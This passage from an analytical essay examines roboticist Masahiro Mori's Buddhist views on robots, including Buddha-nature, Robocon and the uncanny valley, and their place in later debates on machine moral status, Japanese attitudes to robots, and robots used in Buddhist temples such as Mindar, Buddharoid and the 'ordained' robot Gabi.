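Mori also did not think that respect makes a thing untouchable. At the end of the 2009 interview, he told Paré and Grimaud about a traveller who came to a very poor temple in winter. The priest had no firewood, so he chopped up a statue of the Buddha and burned it to keep them warm. The traveller was astonished, but the priest thought nothing of it, and Mori said that this was more like the spirit of Buddhism. He had just explained that statues are only temporary instruments. Paré suggested that one could then also take a robot apart if need be. "Yes!" Mori answered, and laughed.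 It was a light remark after a long conversation, but it fits the chapter, where respecting a car mostly means driving it properly.

### What Mori thought about machine minds

The argument does not require a robot to have a mind, and Mori was much more cautious when asked about minds directly. His interviewer, Kageki, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that humans are machines and that people can build them. Mori agreed that some aspects of humans are like machines, but said, "No one can explain whether an object can bear a mind." He said he did not know whether a computer would one day be in a bad mood or dislike someone. He thought humans would never solve the problem.

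He went a little further when discussing his late friend Ichiro Kato, a pioneer of humanoid robots at Waseda University who had believed that the mind can be created. Mori did not think so, "because we really don't know what the mind essentially is". That is a good reason to doubt that engineers could build a mind to specification, or recognise one if they had. But it does little to show that a mind could not arise in a machine, since parents produce minds without knowing what a mind is.

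Mori's 2014 book, *Robotto kōgaku to ningen*, sounds far bolder. The title puns on *kōgaku*, which normally means engineering but which Mori writes with a character for thinking. In the passage Kimura quotes, Mori argues that the boundary between self and other is vague even to common sense, and that in Buddhism there is no self at all. He concludes that giving a robot self-consciousness would be needless meddling. In his view, a robot is already an awakened being, just as it is, and does not go astray as humans do.

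Kimura, a scholar of religion, was puzzled by this for three reasons. Mori knew that researchers were starting to give robots abilities that resemble self-awareness, but he dismissed the effort as unnecessary. He also treated it as obvious that a machine could be awakened without ever having practised Buddhism. Finally, he described animals elsewhere in the book as "machines without gaps", which made him sound like a mechanist, someone who explains living things as machinery. Kimura could not see how that view fitted with Buddhism.

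Kimura concluded that the remark about animals had bothered him because he had not properly understood emptiness. On his reading of Mori, people who understand emptiness only intellectually still separate living things from robots, although both consist of the same elements of the universe and exist only as long as certain conditions hold. Mori uses the Sanskrit word *saṃskāra* for the force that forms all of them, and explains it with household appliances, which look very different but run on a few effects of electricity, such as heating and magnetism. These effects in turn come down to electricity. If the universe contained nothing but electricity, electricity would be *saṃskāra*. An animal and a robot would then differ only in how complex they are.

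This is a good answer to his worry about mechanism, because Mori is not reducing animals to dead matter if he does not think matter is dead. It also helps explain why he saw no need for self-consciousness. If belief in a separate self leads people astray, an engineer who built that belief into a robot would give the robot the same problem.

The argument does less to explain how a robot could be awakened. In Buddhism, awakening normally means that someone who was deluded sees through the delusion. A robot without a mind was never deluded, but the same is true of any mindless object. If "awakened" just means free of delusion, the 2014 claim is compatible with what Mori told Kageki, because a robot can be free of delusion without having a mind. But it would then be a misreading to take the claim as a report of machine consciousness.

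Kimura also sees something religious in the uncanny valley. The theologian Rudolf Otto wrote that people feel both dread and fascination before the holy, and Kimura thinks robots strike people as "other" in a similar way. The comparison is rather loose, because Otto's two feelings occur together, while Mori puts attraction and unease at different points along his curve.

Western writers often trace Japanese robotics to Shinto or to animism, the belief that things have spirits. Kimura (2016), in *Machine Connecting a Human to a Human*, says Mori's position differs because it rests on dependent arising and emptiness. Mori himself told Paré and Grimaud that he did not know much about Shinto. He was also unusual among Japanese roboticists in connecting the design of robots with the question of how to live. Kimura had met few who did, and the roboticists who read philosophy mostly wanted help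 with technical problems, such as what it means for a robot to recognise something.

### The Mukta Institute

Mori founded the Mukta Research Institute around 1970, with 28 people who shared his outlook. He felt that the university was full of closed minds, and the institute was supposed to open them. According to his interview with Paré and Grimaud, its members held brainstorming sessions and paid the rent by advising companies on technical matters. They also built mechanical animals, including a motorless snake on wheels (1979) that moved like a skater.

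The name uses the Sanskrit word *mukta* for *jizai*, an unobstructed freedom of mind that Mori thought "freedom" and "liberty" could not translate. The Japanese characters have two readings, one meaning being oneself consciously and the other existing naturally. Mori said that *jizai* combines the two, and that nobody has it as long as there is a barrier between self and others. *Jizai* differs from the freedom to do as one likes, which assumes such a barrier.

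Accounts of how Mori came to Buddhism differ. He told Paré and Grimaud that the institute's members once decided to spend their year-end party meditating at a temple, because drinking soon got boring. The priest asked whether people who called themselves an institute of free research even knew what freedom was, and told them to study it. "That's how it all began," Mori said. *The Metaphysical Can Opener* also dates his intense interest in Buddhism to after he founded the institute. But Kimura, drawing on the 2014 book, traces his interest to his time as an engineering student, when he took to heart the criticism that engineers have no philosophy. He may have felt the need for a philosophy as a student and begun serious study of Buddhism much later.

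By the 1980s Mori was using Buddhism to get people to think differently. When Schodt visited him in 1986, Mori set a marker pen alight and said it was really a lamp. He also said that "to learn the Buddhist way is to perceive oneself as a robot", adapting Dōgen, who taught that to learn about oneself is to forget oneself. In 1987, as the new chairman of the Robotics Society of Japan, he wrote to its members about the *Heart Sutra*, a short text on emptiness. He told them that a robot has a form, but the possible forms and uses of robots are infinite, so building them could be a source of "spiritual enjoyment". This is easy to follow as advice on creativity, and an engineer could take it without believing anything about Buddha-nature.

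### Robot contests

Robocon, the robot contest Mori founded, gave him his favourite example of Buddhism in practice. According to the introduction to Paré and Grimaud's interview, it began in 1981. Miyasaka (1999), in *Practical Examples of Manufacturing Education through the NHK Robot Contest*, dates the start to June 1988, when the broadcaster NHK wrote to his technical college inviting students to build a car that could carry a 60-kilogram person 50 metres on two ordinary batteries. The dates may refer to different events, with the televised contest coming later.

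Mori thought that students absorbed in building a robot forgot themselves, until only the robot was left. He called this state "making-things *samadhi*", after the Buddhist word for deep concentration. He compared it to a photographer forgetting himself and becoming the scene in the viewfinder. According to Kimura, Mori believed that such students were living out the *Diamond Sutra*, a text in which a thing is what it is only because it is not a fixed thing. The students stop distinguishing themselves from the machine and grow as people because of it. Kimura suspects that most of them would not have understood this explanation.

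Kimura reports that Mori called the robots bodhisattvas, beings who help others to awaken, and gave this as a reason why they have Buddha-nature. This differs from the argument in the 1974 chapter, where a rock has Buddha-nature simply because it exists, because the robot in the contest has done something for the students. That sets robots apart from most rocks, but not from other things that absorb the person making them, such as a violin or a boat. On this argument, the robot is valuable for what it does to people, which leaves open whether the robot itself has any interests to respect. It is also not obvious that students forget themselves in a contest they want to win.

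### Greed, brakes and the power of machines

Mori did not think that all technology was good for people. He told Kageki that its bad side can appear strongly and that "we need to save technology from becoming negative". In a television interview broadcast in 2019, he used a car to explain how to do this. Drivers and engineers have to make acceleration and braking work together, which he saw as a case of non-dual thinking, where opposites are treated as parts of one whole. Marui (2022) reports in *The Idea of Fusing Duality into Unity* that Mori applied the same idea to good and bad. In his view, both go back to a common ground that is neither, so people who can control their own minds can turn something bad into something good. The car example does not explain how to decide when to brake.

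He was more specific in a 2011 book whose title means "Learn to step back". Kimura explains that Mori thought science and technology had become too closely tied to greed. Mori believed that progress always moves outward, so he wanted engineers to step back into their own minds, free themselves from greed and then invent a different kind of technology. He did not want people to go back to older tools or settle for less. One of his examples was a boat with no engine that uses the river's current to move forward. He was unimpressed by robot pets, which people were using for comfort, and thought they developed only a low level of inner life.

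Mori had already explained in 1974 that this mattered because people now live with machines and cannot do without them, and the two together have more power than either has alone. He wrote that people must become spiritually mature enough to control that power, and that this is the job of religion. It is an odd demand from someone who had argued that people do not really operate machines, unless he meant it in the conventional sense, in which drivers can be careless. Kimura's doubt is more practical, since Mori had Buddhism in mind and many Japanese people now encounter Buddhism only at funerals.

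## Mori's Buddhism in debates about the moral status of machines

Mori asked people to respect their machines mainly because doing so would improve the people. Debates about moral status are instead about whether a machine has interests that count for its own sake, so that someone could wrong it even if no human was worse off. Later writers have brought Mori into these debates anyway. They have also used his ideas to explain why Japan seems to welcome robots, and those ideas come up again now that temples have their own robots.

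### Compassion for robots

According to Borody, Mori held that people owe humanoid robots the same compassion that they owe living beings, because robots are also "dimensions of the Buddha-nature of Compassion". Borody finds the same idea in the uncanny valley. Buddhists trace suffering to craving (*tṛṣṇā*), above all the craving for a permanent self. On his reading, the cold prosthetic hand is a metaphor for human nature ruled by craving, which people ought to find strange. A designer who copies human beings as they are therefore also copies the craving that Buddhists try to overcome.

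The best evidence for the claim about compassion is a line Borody quotes from the start of *The Buddha in the Robot*, where Mori says that robots have "the potential for attaining buddhahood". This is a stronger claim than saying that a robot obeys the law that moves everything. If a robot could become a buddha, a Buddhist would have some reason to help it do so.

But Mori does not develop this in the chapter on robots. He asks there for respect rather than compassion, and he never says that a machine can suffer. He even introduces the thermostat as a case "where mentality is not involved", and in his argument he treats it the same way as the car and the robot.

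Mori's remarks in a 2011 newspaper interview, which Borody also quotes, sound more like compassion. Mori said that robots, plants, stones and humans "all have a spirit", so people can communicate with them. He said that a squeaking door hinge was crying "Please oil me!", and that when he thanked his chopsticks, they told him to enjoy his meal. It is hard to know how literally he meant this. Either way, people oil the hinge because it needs oil to work, and Mori's view gives humanoid robots, which Borody singles out, no more consideration than a pair of chopsticks.

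The claim that Buddhism inspired the valley is weaker still. Borody says that Mori was an avid practising Buddhist when he conceived it, but *The Metaphysical Can Opener* dates his intense interest in Buddhism to later. Borody admits that *The Buddha in the Robot* never mentions the valley. The book does contain a graph, but it is about greed rather than how robots look. Mori drew it to show that desire in nature stops at a limit, and he compares human craving to a bomb in which one burning desire ignites the next. His 2005 amendment is also poor evidence, since he wrote it 35 years after he drew the curve.

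Most arguments about moral status start from sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain and pleasure. On this view a robot counts morally if it can suffer, and Buddha-nature matters only if it brings that capacity. *Ethics of In/Sentience*, a post on a Buddhist discussion forum, holds that compassion presupposes something that can suffer, so compassion for a rock is misplaced, but goodwill towards it is not. This distinction suits Mori well, since he asks for goodwill. The post also points out that once people recognise a thing as sentient, they must weigh its interests against those of others, such as a dog. Goodwill towards chopsticks does not require this.

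Other Buddhist and academic writers also make sentience the test. In the National University of Singapore's *Why Robot Monks Cannot Replace Human Faith*, Associate Professor Chia, a scholar of Buddhism, argues that AI cannot replace religion, and his first reason is that robots are not sentient beings. *Expanding Sentience* (Simonds, 2023) considers from a Tibetan Buddhist perspective whether plants, bacteria and AI might be sentient. The two could disagree about a particular machine while agreeing that its sentience would settle the question. Mori's views would have been little help in applying this test, because he thought the question of machine minds unanswerable.

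*The In(significance) of Sentience* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Dharma Studies*, rejects that test. Drawing partly on Jain ethics, it proposes intelligence instead, defined as problem-solving and goal-directed behaviour, and argues that this is easier to measure and could cover plants and AI. By this measure, Mori's robot that looks for a socket when its battery runs low would have some moral standing, unlike a rock. But a property is not morally important just because it is easy to measure. Unplugging the robot would frustrate its goal, and the paper's critics will ask why that is bad for the robot if it feels nothing.

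Another approach bases moral concern on relationships rather than on anything inside the machine. The newsletter writer melpine, in *robo monks*, argues that Buddhists need not prove that an AI is sentient before treating it with respect, because practising respect towards beings of uncertain status makes people more respectful, while treating an AI with contempt only cultivates contempt. This argument is very close to Mori's rule for living and has the same gap. The reason for respecting machines would disappear if people could be rude to them without becoming ruder to each other. melpine also judges any technology by whether it increases or reduces the suffering of "biological existence", which leaves out the AI.

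In an online discussion, *Do Robots have Buddha Nature?*, the Zen priest Kokuu (2023) called Mori's chapter "pretty conventional Buddhadharma", meaning ordinary Buddhist teaching. Jundo, who founded the group, thought Mori "a little wacky sometimes" but a pioneer. He doubted what the chapter says about "the Buddha's will" and typhoons. Kokuu replied that human creativity also arises from causes and conditions, so an invention never comes from its inventor alone. He also suggested that cars contribute to global warming and so to extreme weather, which is a better defence of the typhoon passage than any in the chapter. The participants went on to discuss how much foolishness readers should forgive in an author, but not what people owe a robot.

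Travagnin (2026) makes more use of Mori in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?* *Upāya* is a skilful means, a method for leading people towards awakening, and a *kalyāṇamitra* is a virtuous friend who guides them there. She cites Mori's view that Buddha-nature pervades everything, including AI, as one reason to think that an AI could be such a friend. This is a weak reason, because on his view things that cannot guide anyone, such as gravel, have Buddha-nature too. His remarks on robot contests would have supported her case better, since he thought that building a robot had helped students to forget themselves. But a robot that helps in this way is still more like a skilful means than a virtuous friend.

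### Does Buddhism make Japan readier for robots?

Pope and Metzler objected to Mori's account of agency, but they also thought his book mattered for the social acceptance of robots. They took it as an especially clear statement of a Buddhist vision of robotics and contrasted that vision with the usual views in the Abrahamic religions of the West. Many people have drawn the same contrast. The manga artist Osamu Tezuka told *The New York Times* in 1982 that the Japanese, unlike Christians, see people, insects and rocks as one, and so "accept robots easily". The same article reported that Japan had 140 robot manufacturers and the United States 20, and that Shinto priests often blessed new industrial robots while the workers applauded. More recently, Danit Gal, whom Travagnin cites, has argued that East Asian users increasingly treat AI as a partner, and that Japan has done so earliest and most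 consistently.

Borody himself supplies some of the evidence against this. Japanese literature before the Second World War was full of fear of machines, which the scholar Miri Nakamura calls the "mechanical uncanny". A centuries-old sense that all things are one should have calmed people in the 1930s as well. The blessings also faded out in the late 1980s, when an official at the manufacturer Kawasaki explained that the company had too many robots to name. And the robotics professors who avoided androids in the 1990s, for fear of turning the public against robots, clearly did not assume that a Buddhist public would accept whatever they built.

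Scholars use the term "techno-animism" for the treatment of technology as animate or spirited. Okuno Takuji applied a Japanese version of the term to robots in 2001. His critics object that he treated animism as a permanent trait of a whole region, much as older Western writing assigned fixed traits to "the Orient". Fabio Gygi (2018) and Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White (2023) look instead at how companies, designers and governments make robots seem alive, and at what people do with particular machines. On this account, a robot pet seems to have a heart because a company designed and marketed it to give that impression, and the idea that the Japanese have a special feeling for robots is good for the national brand.

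Official plans fit this explanation well. Borody mentions *Innovation 25*, a government programme of 2007 that aimed to put personal humanoid robots in every home and school by 2025. It did not meet that goal. He also cites a professor, Ono Goro, who argued that the Japanese would rather live with humanoid robots than with foreign workers. A country with an ageing population and a reluctance to admit immigrants has reasons unrelated to Buddha-nature for promoting robots.

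Surveys are a more direct test. In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots*, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave 467 people from seven countries a 14-question scale of negative attitudes toward robots. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants came from universities and the rest from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the results do not represent whole nations, and they are now almost twenty years old. If Buddhism made people much more positive about robots, the survey should still have shown some sign of it, but it did not.

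Kimura thinks that religion may influence Japanese roboticists without their noticing. That is possible, but such an influence is hard to distinguish from no influence at all. Mori is also a poor example of what Japanese people absorb from their culture, because he came to his views through years of Buddhist study that few of his colleagues shared. His book argues from emptiness, although his talk of spirits in hinges and chopsticks sounds like techno-animism. He had to argue that robots have Buddha-nature because his readers did not already believe it.

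### Robots in temples

The best-known Buddhist robot is Mindar, which the Zen temple Kōdai-ji in Kyoto introduced in 2019. It represents Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, who according to the *Lotus Sutra* can take any form that will help people. Hiroshi Ishiguro's colleagues at Osaka University built it with the temple's staff. Realistic skin covers its face and hands, but most of its body is bare metal, wires and motors, and it cannot walk. The project cost about 100 million yen, roughly 900,000 US dollars at the time.

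Mindar gives a 25-minute sermon on the *Heart Sutra*. It answers questions from people in a projected audience with replies that three priests wrote in advance, and it does not run on AI. Honda Dōryū, one of the three, told Schodt that they had struggled to justify using an android at all, since human priests normally preach. They decided to make the audience think about what humans have and robots lack, and chose *bonnō*, the greed, hatred and delusion that cause suffering. The sermon teaches that people who understand emptiness can empathise with others and grow closer to them.

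This is close to Mori's claim in his 2014 book that a robot is already awakened because it does not go astray. But Mori used the robot's lack of delusion to raise its standing, while the priests used it to turn the audience's attention back to human beings. Schodt states that Mori had no connection to the priests' robot, but he thinks it illustrates Mori's theories and that its exposed machinery seems to be a concession to the uncanny valley. This is strange because a lifelike face on a metal skeleton is the kind of mismatch that MacDorman blames for eeriness.

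Gotō Tenshō, the temple's chief steward when the project began, said that Mindar would never die and would keep "updating itself and evolving", and hoped that AI would one day make it wise. In a survey by Osaka University, some visitors found it warm and surprisingly human, and others found it fake. Some people wept at the sermon. For *Exposure to robot preachers undermines religious commitment* (2023), Joshua Jackson and colleagues studied people who had heard the sermon and found that they considered an android preacher less credible than a human one. The researchers concluded that automating religious work would probably weaken religious commitment.

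Buddhistdoor Global's *Does Artificial Intelligence Have Buddha-nature?*, which develops the argument of *Does AI Have Buddha-Nature?*, defends Mindar without mentioning Mori. It argues that if insentient things have Buddha-nature, a robot can embody Kannon as a statue does, and the only question is how well. It also argues that Mindar acts as a bodhisattva if its presence helps sentient beings towards liberation, whether or not it is sentient. The article cites a scripture in which bodhisattvas become food for the hungry and medicine for the sick. Mori called contest robots bodhisattvas for much the same reason. Being a bodhisattva in this sense implies little about moral status, since the bodhisattvas who become food are meant to be eaten.

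In February 2026, Kyoto University and two companies unveiled Buddharoid, a robot monk that can hold a conversation, at Shōren-in temple in Kyoto. Kyoto University's *Development of Buddhist AI Humanoid Robot ‘Buddharoid’* (2026) describes it as a Chinese Unitree G1 humanoid running BuddhaBot-Plus, a system built on ChatGPT that finds phrases in Buddhist scriptures and then generates an explanation of them. The researchers also trained the robot to walk slowly and solemnly, bow and put its palms together. According to Adnkronos' *Japanese Group Develops Buddhist AI Humanoid Robot* (2026), they decided to build a body after a project with the chatbot in Bhutan suggested that a physical form would matter in religious settings.

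The robot's makers say that humanoid robots could perform rituals and give instruction that only human practitioners have given until now. They also suggest that robots trained on management philosophy could advise companies, as Mori's institute did to earn money. The robot's advice is still too generic to be very impressive. When Seiji Kumagai, the professor who leads the project and is himself a monk, asked about personal relationships, the robot told him to reflect on his closeness with people and "maintain an inner balance", according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Kyoto University develops AI monk robot equipped with Buddhist scriptures*. The university's statement names Mindar and Pepper, a robot that chants at funerals, as forerunners, but does not mention Mori.

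The Jogye Order, South Korea's largest Buddhist order, held a precept ceremony for another Unitree G1 in Seoul on 6 May 2026. The Korea Times' *Buddhist sect welcomes humanoid robot Gabi with precept ceremony* (2026) reports that the robot, in a grey and brown robe, promised to devote itself to the Buddha and received the name Gabi. A monk hung a 108-bead rosary on it and put a sticker on its arm in place of the usual small incense burn. The Next Web's *A $13,500 Unitree robot was ‘ordained’ at Seoul’s Jogyesa Temple* adds that a manager of the order had recorded the robot's answers beforehand, that someone operated it by remote control, and that Unitree had lent it for the day.

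The order had practical reasons to seek attention. The share of South Koreans who are Buddhist fell from 22.8 percent in 2005 to 15.5 percent in 2015, and the number of new trainee monks and nuns each year fell from 510 in 1993 to 151 in 2017. Festivals, DJs and the robot have made Buddhism fashionable among young people, but The Straits Times' *As South Korean Buddhism woos Gen Z, how hip is too hip?* (2026) reports that the number of Buddhists has not changed.

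The Next Web still finds something serious in the ceremony. It argues that a tradition in which trees can have Buddha-nature can accept a robot in a ritual more easily than Christianity can, and it praises the five precepts that the order rewrote for machines. Gabi promised to respect life, not to damage other robots or objects, to obey humans and not talk back, not to deceive, and to save energy by not overcharging. The monks consulted Gemini and ChatGPT when drafting the precepts. Venerable Seong Won, who runs the order's cultural affairs, hopes they will become basic principles for a society that lives with robots.

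Neither The Korea Times nor The Next Web mentions Mori in its account of the ceremony. Mori told people how to behave towards machines, whereas the five precepts govern only the conduct of robots. The precept against damaging other robots, for example, would not apply to a person who smashed Gabi.
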